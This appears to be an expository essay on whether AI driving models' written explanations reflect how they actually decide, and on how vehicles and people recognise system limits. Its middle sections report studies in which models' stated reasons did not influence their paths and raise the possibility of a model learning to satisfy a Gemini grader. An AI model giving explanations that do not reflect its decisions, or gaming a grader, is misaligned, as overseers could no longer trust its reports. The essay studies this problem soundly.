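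A model might write that it will nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right side, and then output a path. The researchers reran the model with the same camera images and recent motion but an edited reason, and measured the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. In some runs they deleted the reason or replaced it with meaningless punctuation of the same length. In others they changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or inserting a decision from another scene.

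A path can move even when the meaning of the text stays the same, because the model calculates it from the exact words. To allow for this, the researchers also fed in a paraphrase of the original reason for every scene and subtracted the movement it caused:

effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase.

If a rewritten decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.4 metres, the change in meaning would account for 0.5 metres. Finally, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance.

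| Edit to the reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced with meaningless text | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision rewritten | 8% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision to contradict the original changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA showed much the same pattern on a second set of driving scenes. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to a rewritten decision but hardly at all to a negated one, which is odd if it was using the meaning. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning.

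Even for Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since losing all sight of the road should matter a great deal. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the model's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, a significant distance on a road.

A car that responds only weakly to changes in its written explanation isn't necessarily driving badly. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the text to say that the road is clear, the car should still stop. The text might also be accurate without influencing the car's path. A pedestrian could cause both the stop and the sentence about stopping, much as a human driver may brake first and explain why afterwards.

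The KAIST team therefore also changed the scene. They took 425 objects that the models had named in their reasons, erased them from the camera images along with their shadows and reflections, and reran every model except ORION. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing objects, an encouraging sign that the models were describing what the cameras showed. But the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre in the new reasons. The researchers judged this by inspecting the outputs, so it is unclear how often it happened.

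They also compared unedited reasons with the paths that accompanied them. When AutoVLA's stated reason was a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. The comparison probably makes the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. On a road that bends right, a car can move slightly left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started, and the comparison appears to count that as a contradiction.

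AutoVLA's results show why one test is not enough. Its explanations matched its turns 93% of the time, but changing them had little effect on where it went. Someone who only watched the car and read its explanations would think they were guiding it.

### Right answers and good driving

A model may also give poor reasons because it fails to identify which parts of a scene matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this using recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Suppose a car is approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a van parked at the roadside. The car keeps going because the light is green. The pedestrian has no effect yet but would if they stepped into the road, and the van is irrelevant. The test contains 7,285 questions about such differences, for example whether the car would have kept going if the light had been red.

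The test covered thirteen models, ten built for driving and three general-purpose. Guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, and four driving models scored below chance. Unreadable answers were counted as wrong, so some of those four models' low scores may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Alpamayo-1.5, which builds on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 36.9%, so training it to drive may have removed much of its ability to answer such questions.

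Chembu and colleagues also measured how closely each model's path matched the human driver's. The error in a model's path had almost no correlation with its score on the questions (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The analysis also compares models with each other, so it can't show whether a given model drives better when its reasons are good. Still, it weakens the case for inferring that a car drives well because it talks sensibly about traffic.

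Studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons affect its driving. In an additional test by Chembu and colleagues, replacing the reasons left the model's path unchanged, but the test used only one scene. The KAIST experiment covered 349 driving events and found an effect. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that on a separate benchmark, VLADriveBench, the model's reasoning also influenced its driving, while ORION's did not. On balance, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons probably affect where it goes, though less than a passenger reading them would assume.

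### Training for faithful reasons

The weak link between a model's written reasons and its driving may partly result from how companies train it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the written reasons stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding accurate paths does not directly reward faithful reasons.

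The researchers then rewarded consistency as well. A second model, called Pinocchio, checked whether each step was consistent with the one before, from the camera image to a description of the scene, a justification, a manoeuvre and finally a path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all the steps were consistent in 61.4% of cases after this training, compared with 43.4% after training for accurate paths alone. The average path error rose by about 4%, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

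Google's Gemini labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio and later graded the results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. In a check that limits this concern, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues also hoped that faithful reasoning would help in rare emergencies. They added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model gave both an appropriate reason and an appropriate path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. Chance could easily explain the difference, and both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

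Consistency is also a weaker property than faithfulness, as the paper acknowledges. A model could pick its path in some other way and still write a reason consistent with it. Ruling this out would take experiments like KAIST's, in which researchers change the reason and check whether the path changes too.

### Checking the words against the path

A car could also compare the reason it gives with its path while driving and raise an alarm when they disagree. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 reasons and paths that Alpamayo-1.5 produced in a simulator.

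Human annotators first judged the reasons without looking at the paths. They rejected 50 of the 150, mostly for describing something the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

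A disagreement between words and path is therefore a useful warning sign. The researchers automated the check by giving a language model the written reason, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. The lane position keeps the model from mistaking an ordinary bend for a turn. With Claude Opus 5.5, the check caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs.

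It did less well as a safety alarm because many mismatches are harmless. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, so if safe paths were flagged at the same rate in ordinary driving, there would be about two false alarms every second. With a smaller language model, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

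Speed is another obstacle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 52 metres. A specialised model that outputs only probabilities took about a tenth of a second, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. The check also assumes that the reason is reliable, and in this study people had already removed unreliable reasons. If the driving model reports a cyclist who isn't there and swerves to avoid them, its reason will match its path even though the reason is false.

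### From explained to rightly trusted

An explanation should increase someone's trust in a decision only if good decisions come with convincing explanations more often than bad ones do. Suppose 1 in 100 of a car's decisions is wrong, and the car gives a convincing reason for 95% of its right decisions. If it also gives a convincing reason for 95% of its wrong decisions, a passenger given such a reason still faces a 1 in 100 chance that the decision is wrong. If it does so for only 20% of its wrong decisions, the chance falls to about 1 in 470. A model that writes fluent explanations for all its decisions is close to the first case, so a passenger who feels reassured by them is trusting it too much.

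How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the person can check. A grid operator can test a recommended switching action in a simulation, so a reason that proves true there is a good one even if the AI arrived at the recommendation in a different way.

A faithful explanation matters much more to an engineer investigating a crash. If the log records a cyclist as the reason the car swerved, when the car really reacted to a shadow, the engineer may spend weeks improving how it handles cyclists and leave the fault in place. A regulator who accepted the log as evidence could make the same mistake.

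When a robotaxi displays a caption saying that it slowed down for a cyclist, the passenger can look out of the window and see whether there is a cyclist, but not whether the cyclist is why the car slowed down. Fifty rides with accurate captions are good evidence that the car can describe a street, but the captions are weaker evidence about its driving than the rides themselves.

The driver of a Level 2 car can check an explanation only by looking at the road. A message such as "Obstacle ahead" can help if it makes the driver look up, but it makes the car less safe if the driver goes back to their phone, satisfied that the car has detected the obstacle.

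## Knowing the limits of the system

A message such as "Obstacle ahead" tells a driver what the car has detected. A warning that the cameras can barely see would often be more useful, because that is when the driver has to take over. But the car can give that warning only if its software recognises the conditions it handles badly.

"Awareness of limits" can loosely describe a machine that detects when it is close to its limits and slows down, stops or calls for help. It can also describe a person who knows where the machine is likely to fail. A driver who knows that the car fails in fog can take over even if the software detects nothing wrong. A robotaxi passenger who has never thought about fog is safe if the car pulls over in time.

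### The operational design domain

A vehicle's operational design domain is the official statement of its limits. It might allow mapped roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, by day or night, in light rain but not in snow. Software can check some of these conditions against a map or a clock before the trip begins. Others, such as fog or standing water, can appear during the trip, and the car has to detect them.

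When a Level 3 car approaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, an alert for the driver to resume driving. A driverless car has to stop safely on its own. A car can easily give minutes of warning before the end of a mapped motorway, but not before a fog bank. At 110 km/h it covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, so it can give ten seconds' warning only if it detects the fog from about 300 metres away.

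California requires companies that run driverless services to disclose their operational design domains, and its Department of Motor Vehicles publishes descriptions online. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) opposed extending the disclosure rule to pilot services and to later changes, partly because those descriptions already exist. The public can learn from these descriptions where and when a company may operate, but not whether the car drives well in every listed condition or whether the list covers everything the car will meet.

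### Noise and ignorance

A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be wrong because demand is partly random. Even an excellent model cannot predict exactly when several million people will switch on their ovens. The forecast can also be wrong because the model was trained on few or no days like tomorrow. Data from more such days would reduce the second kind of error but not the first.

An operator can handle noise by keeping enough power stations in reserve to cover the usual errors. When the errors come from ignorance, nobody knows how large they might be, so the operator needs a different forecast or a much bigger reserve.

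A single probability does not distinguish an unclear input from an unfamiliar one. A perception model that outputs a 50% chance of a pedestrian may be processing a familiar but blurred shape, or something unlike anything in its training data. An unfamiliar input may not lower the model's confidence at all, as in the earlier example of a model that classified a flooded underpass as a shallow puddle with 99.9994% confidence.

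One way to detect gaps in what a model has learned is to train an ensemble of several models for the same task, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data. On an ordinary day, five demand models might all forecast between 9,950 and 10,050 megawatts (MW). On a day hotter than any in their records, their forecasts might range from 11,800 to 13,600 MW, because they had no training examples from such hot days to bring their forecasts together. The operator should then rely on none of them. But models that share training data can make the same mistakes. Five puddle models trained only on dry road and shallow puddles would probably all classify the flood as a puddle.

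Engineers can also check whether an input resembles the training data. If the puddles in training had an average reflection of 2 and typically varied by 0.3, a flood with a reflection of 5 differs from the average by ten times the usual variation. Software could flag it without using the model's output. The check is much harder with camera images, because every new image differs from the training images in some way and most differences are harmless. For example, the car should treat a bus in an unfamiliar colour like any other bus.

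### Putting a margin on a demand forecast

Conformal prediction uses only a model's past errors to add a margin of error to its forecasts. It works on a black box because nobody has to know how the model made the forecast.

One way to set a margin for a demand forecast is to record how far the forecast was off on each of 99 past days that the model did not train on, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the 90th as the margin. If that error is 400 MW and tomorrow's forecast is 12,000 MW, the operator sees a range from 11,600 to 12,400 MW.

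The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual demand, provided that tomorrow is like the past days. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 days (99 past days and tomorrow) is equally likely. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the margin. Ties can only raise this probability. With n past errors, ranked from smallest to largest, the margin is the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

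Now suppose that the hottest of the 99 days reached 34°C and a heat wave brings 41°C. Air conditioners run all night, demand reaches 13,500 MW, and the forecast is off by 1,500 MW, almost four times the margin. The mathematics is still correct, but it assumes that the new day resembles the past ones, and this day does not. The display still shows the usual margin of 400 MW, so it gives the operator no hint of the problem.

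The margin can also mislead in an ordinary summer, because the 90% is an average over all days. If one day in ten is hot, the range could be right on every cool day and wrong on every hot one and still cover 90% of days. A separate margin for hot days would help, but the rule needs at least nine past hot days to give a 90% margin, and with exactly nine it uses the largest error among them. Conformal prediction therefore measures noise well but is weak at measuring uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which is more dangerous.

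### A competition for agents that raise alarms

*Learning to run a power network with trust* describes a 2021 competition that tested whether an AI agent could warn an operator before it lost control of a grid. About 100 people took part. Their agents ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps through 24 separate weeks, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line roughly once a day. An agent failed if any consumers lost power.

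Agents could send an alarm naming which of three regions they expected to have trouble. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the failure. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, since an operator would have time to study the problem. They also gave each agent an attention budget to represent the operator's limited patience. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another.

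For an agent that failed t minutes after its alarm, the score was

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × region factor,

where the region factor was 1 for the correct region and 0.67 for a wrong one. An alarm 45 minutes ahead was 10 minutes from the ideal, so it earned 100 × (1 − 10/25) = 60 points.

| What happened during the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No failure | 100 |
| Failure, alarm 35 minutes before, correct region | 100 |
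| Failure, alarm 45 minutes before, correct region | 60 |
| Failure, alarm 45 minutes before, wrong region | 40 |
| Failure, alarm 15 minutes before, correct region | 20 |
| Failure without a valid alarm | −200 |

This score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. The only penalty for a false alarm was the loss of part of the agent's budget.

The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In the winner's three other failures, the best-timed alarm came 10 minutes before the failure, just too late to count. These failures often followed the sudden loss of a heavily used line, which the agent could not foresee.

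The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. It sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in total, since failed weeks ended early. Perhaps one in 16 gave valid warning of a failure, though some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then survived. An operator could probably tolerate a false alarm every day or two, but a driver who faced 15 false alarms for each real one would soon stop responding.

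The organisers also tried simple alarm rules on two agents of their own, one that never acted and one that used simulations to choose its actions. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent, but only 10 for the active one. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active agent solved the easy problems itself, so the remaining failures were harder to predict. If this holds more widely, people may get less warning from a capable system than from a poor one, though they would need it less often.

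No operators took part. The attention budget was a guess about human patience, and the organisers concluded that even the best agents were not yet trustworthy enough. In a 2023 competition, agents had to flag the lines whose sudden loss they predicted they could not handle, which addressed the failures that the 2021 winner had been unprepared for. AI4REALNET is continuing this work with its failure-prediction software.

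### How people respond to stated limits

Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people in a simulator supervise a car that drove itself through snow. Those who saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope trusted the car less than the others did and took over faster when they had to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is sensible if the display never misses a problem. If it misses one, for example because the car fails to detect fog, these drivers may be worse off than people with no display, who had to watch the road.

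People can lose some trust in a self-driving car when it asks them to take over, even if the request is correct. In a simulator study with 31 people, average trust fell from 5.5 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale after the first takeover request and then recovered. The drop may have been unfair, since the car had correctly recognised a limit, but people had also just learned that the limit existed.

A follow-up with 47 people tested the effect of advance notice. Before the main drive, some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over, and they experienced such a malfunction in a practice drive. When one occurred during the main drive, their trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among people without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and soon recovered. Hearing about the weakness did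 not significantly reduce initial trust.

This could encourage carmakers to be frank, since owners may not hold it against them. It is weaker evidence about whether people's trust is well calibrated. The groups had only 11 or 12 people each, and the car announced its malfunction and stopped safely every time. People who stay calm after a safe stop might also stay calm while a car fails without any announcement.

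Khastgir and colleagues (2018) taught people about the abilities and limits of an automated car before they used it in a simulator. The 56 participants used a more capable system and a less capable one. Teaching raised trust in both to about the same level. If people had used what they learned to calibrate their trust, they should have trusted the more capable system more. Being told about the limits seems to have reassured them regardless of what the limits were.

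Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. In *Missing Pieces*, they gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Showing a range instead of a single figure raised trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by making the possible error visible. Cautious wording also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool when their trust was low, even though it did not improve the estimates.

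Information about individual decisions works better than a general statement. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to use facts such as age and job to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
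| Its answer, and that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also beat the model's 80% accuracy, so they must have rejected some of its errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers. Knowing the overall accuracy hardly helped, probably because it gave people no way to tell which answers to reject.

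The researchers gave half of the model's errors low confidence and the other half high confidence. People who saw either kind of extra information followed fewer of the low-confidence errors, but more of the high-confidence ones, than people who saw only the answers. A confidence display can therefore make the errors it fails to flag more harmful. Whether it is worth having depends on what share of errors it fails to flag. The researchers set that share at half, but it could be much higher for a car in smoke.

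### Smoke, floods and poor visibility

Three cases from 2026 show how a vehicle can fail when it reaches the limits of its system. On 20 June an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid firefighters at work. No cones marked off the scene. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee then guided it into reverse, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles and says this was the only event of its kind. But Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that the head of NHTSA had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews.

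The Waymo flood recall is different because the car detected the danger. On 20 April an empty robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The fault lay in the response, so a better flood detector would not have fixed it. Waymo's new maps and tighter weather limits, described earlier, could take effect the same day because they shrank the operational design domain rather than repaired the software.

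Another Waymo recall, in July, may combine the two faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

A Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has to detect when its cameras can't see well and get the driver to respond. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, and added software to detect when their view was poor. The NHTSA investigation described earlier covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that, by Tesla's analysis, the improved version might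 have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency also found gaps in Tesla's crash data that could have hidden other cases.

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA suggested that drivers in these crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system or that they had to step in. It asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed Musk would have had little reason to take over in fog and would have depended entirely on the alert. In October, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way.

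### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before it goes.

This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars sat waiting for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to the utilities commission, it reported 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

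The city's transport agency, SFCTA, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles, since Waymo had only 829 there. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Still, crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire.

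Requests for help overwhelmed the staff, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which describes a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. It is harder to say how badly, because the company has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, and at a city hearing in March it declined to disclose how many cars each remote employee covers.

A small increase in requests can cause a long queue. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 18 arrive, most cars wait only a few seconds. If 24 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait six minutes. The waiting cars also block the road for others. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff who dealt with each car separately might struggle to clear the jam.

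Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is fair, but it matters little to the people in the ambulance. Stopping was the right response for each uncertain car, but the same cause stopped many cars at once, as in Wuhan, and Waymo had not arranged enough help for that. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and a car that loses its connection cannot request help.

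Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. That should shorten the queue, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check, which is safer only if the checks were mostly unnecessary. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which gives some support for this, but Waymo has not said how often its staff answered "no".

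### Limits that nobody has listed

Critics of limit detection argue that it works only for dangers that someone has thought of. The recalls partly support this. Zoox improved how its cars handle heavy smoke after one of them drove into it, and Tesla improved its detector after a death. Ensembles and tests for unfamiliar inputs should catch some unforeseen dangers, but neither is certain to.

Engineers can reduce the problem by basing limits on what the car needs instead of on named hazards. A rule that the car must be able to see 100 metres ahead covers smoke, fog, dust, a dirty lens and hazards that nobody has listed. The rule still depends on the car measuring visibility correctly, which was in doubt in the Tesla crashes. Rules based on outside information avoid that weakness. Waymo can keep its cars off a road when heavy rain is forecast, whatever their sensors detect, but the cars will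 also stay away on many days when the road is dry.

A person's knowledge of a system's limits also has gaps, and it goes out of date. A driver may learn how a car behaves in fog, only for an overnight software update to change that behavior.

### When warnings become noise

People tend to ignore warnings that are usually false, and for rare dangers most warnings will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose that one minute of driving in 1,000 is beyond a car's abilities, and its detector flags 95% of those minutes and 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. A driver who gets a warning therefore has about a 9% chance of being in danger, and may reasonably decide that the warnings are a nuisance.

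A less sensitive detector would give fewer false warnings but miss more real dangers. The right balance depends on who receives the warning and how much time they have. A grid operator with 35 minutes can run a simulation to find out whether an alarm is real. A driver can only look up, which takes so little effort that it makes sense even when the chance of danger is 9%. But drivers who have looked up ten times and found no danger may ignore the next warning, and the BlueCruise driver in San Antonio went back to his screen after two alerts.

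A car can act on the warning itself instead of relying on the driver's patience, for instance by slowing down as visibility gets worse. A false alarm then delays the trip slightly, and a real one gives everyone longer to react. But the car must also stop when necessary. The Waymo in San Antonio slowed down for the flood and drove into it anyway.

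## Whether trust can rest on outside evidence instead of understanding

Engineers can't list every situation in which a driving model will fail. Some people conclude that nobody should trust such a system. Others reply that people are right to trust many things they don't understand, because someone has tested those things.

### The argument that AI cannot be worthy of trust

Bailey (2023), in *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, takes the first view. Mark Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, and Scientific American reprinted the essay from The Conversation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

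1. To trust someone, a person must be able to predict what they will do.
2. Predicting what they will do requires some insight into their reasons.
3. Deep neural networks give no such insight, because nobody can find reasons among trillions of parameters.
4. Trust also requires expecting others to act as they should, from ethical motives.
5. AI has no such motives, and doesn't adjust its behaviour to ethical norms or to what others think of it.
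6. AI therefore lacks the qualities that would make it worthy of trust.

Bailey never quite states the second premise, but without it a network's opacity would not make its behaviour unpredictable. The essay's example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and risk injuring its passengers. Unlike the car, a human driver could explain the choice afterwards in terms that other people recognise, and Bailey thinks such explanations support trust.

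Trust needs predictability, but a robotaxi passenger doesn't have to predict every decision, such as which lane the car will choose. The passenger needs good reason to think that the car will arrive without hitting anyone. Lee and See even define trust as involving some uncertainty.

### Aspirin and other drivers

The claim that predicting behavior requires understanding the reasons for it is much weaker. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until pharmacologists worked it out in 1971. Doctors could still predict its effects because they had seen them in many patients. Aircraft autopilots are a common but less convincing example. Passengers seldom know how an autopilot works, but its engineers do, so the passengers are relying on the engineers' understanding.

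People also trust strangers they know nothing about. A driver who goes through a green light trusts the drivers on the other road to stop. Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, counts thousands of people whom a traveller trusts before mid-morning, including everyone who could have poisoned the traveller's breakfast. Schneier calls this social trust and distinguishes it from the interpersonal trust between people who know each other. Social trust depends largely on laws and safeguards that keep strangers' behaviour predictable, whatever they are thinking.

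Bailey's answer about strangers is that people can predict one another because they share human experience. I think this is the essay's best point, though it supports a different conclusion.

A driving test can be short because the examiner and the learner share experience of the world. An examiner who watches a learner in ordinary traffic for forty minutes can assume that the learner would also recognise a flooded underpass. A driving model could pass the same test and then drive into the flood. People therefore need far more evidence about a machine than about a person, but some amount may still be enough.

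The ethical premises are harder to assess. A passenger needs the car to avoid hitting a child, which it can do without caring about the child. A kind driver with bad eyesight is more dangerous than an indifferent one who sees well. But good motives help in situations that nobody planned for. A decent driver who hits someone and loses sight of them will stop and look, even if no instructor told them to. For a self-driving car, engineers have to foresee that case or hope that the car's training covers it.

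Bailey is right that public disapproval doesn't change a car's weights, but it can change what the company does, which is a reason to consider the company as well as the car. Waymo, for example, rewrote its software after its cars illegally passed school buses.

### Learning reliability from a record

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) sets out when people may believe a result they cannot check step by step. The paper is about scientific simulations, such as epidemic models, rather than AI. But a large simulation is opaque in much the same way as a neural network, because no scientist can follow all its calculations.

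According to computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Its proponents borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence, the first of which combines verification and validation. The table shows how each might apply to a driving model.

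| Evidence | In a scientific simulation | In a driving model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | Hardly possible for perception, since no equation defines a pedestrian |
| Validation | The results match measurements | The car drives well in tests |
| Robustness | Differently built models agree | Separately trained networks agree about a scene |
| Past record | Earlier uses succeeded or failed | Crashes per mile |
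| Expert knowledge | Scientists judge the result plausible | Engineers judge the design sound |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert judgement. A driving model therefore lacks part of the best evidence, so its makers have to rely more on tests and on its record.

### When a record lapses

Reliabilism implies only that a process that works in one situation will very probably work in a similar one. Driving software changes over time, unlike the compound in an aspirin tablet. For example, Waymo's record up to August 2025 was a poor guide to how its cars would behave around school buses after a software update that month.

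Suppose a company updates its software every month, and one update in 50 introduces a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. The old record is still useful, because most updates change little. But a passenger would also want to know how often the company's updates have caused trouble and how quickly its engineers noticed, which reflects the company's testing more than the car.

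Conditions also change, and it is hard to tell which conditions count as similar for an opaque model. A person can easily tell a flooded road at dusk from a wet one, but a network may treat them alike, or may respond to a difference no person would notice. The strongest reply to reliabilism seems to be that people can know from a record that a system works without understanding it, but they need some understanding to know which new conditions the record applies to.

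The reply is weaker for grid operators. New lines and solar farms can make a switching program's track record out of date, but an operator who simulates each plan isn't relying on that record alone.

### Whether people's reasons are any clearer

Bailey contrasts opaque networks with people who can explain themselves. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) doubt this contrast, because people who decide about loans or bail often rely on first impressions without realising it and then invent other reasons. They argue that algorithms should give the kind of explanation people give each other, about beliefs and aims, and that demanding an account of the inner workings sets a standard no person meets.

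Half Hour's blog post *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023) makes the point by parodying Bailey's essay. It replaces "AI" with "human", and much of the text still makes sense.

There is some evidence that people apply a double standard. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Their explanation, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

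Holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people may still be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the argument that because opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, nobody should worry that it ought to be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

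Even if people are just as opaque, there are good reasons to hold vehicles and grid software to a higher standard. Engineers can log what a car detected before a crash, and it would be odd to go without that log just because human drivers can't provide one. Shared software is another reason, because a flaw in it affects a whole fleet.

Accepting the kind of explanation that people give each other is also a problem. Some driving models already write such explanations, but in the KAIST experiments, changing them often had little effect on the car's path. If people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, that is a reason to check both people's and models' explanations against their behaviour.

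### Trusting makers and regulators

Passengers don't collect crash statistics or run tests themselves, so if their trust rests on outside evidence, they are trusting whoever produces it, usually the maker, an auditor or a regulator.

Jacovi and colleagues test whether a person's trust is warranted by asking whether it would change if the system got worse. The same question applies to evidence. A company's assurance that its car is safe is weak evidence if the company would say the same about a dangerous car.

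A safety case organises the evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi will not pass a school bus while children are boarding. The claim might depend on the car detecting the flashing lights, the software keeping the car stopped, and remote staff correctly answering the car's queries about the bus. A regulator can demand evidence for each of these without understanding the perception network. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the remote assistant answered incorrectly, so a regulator reading a safety case like this would have had reason to ask how often that happened.

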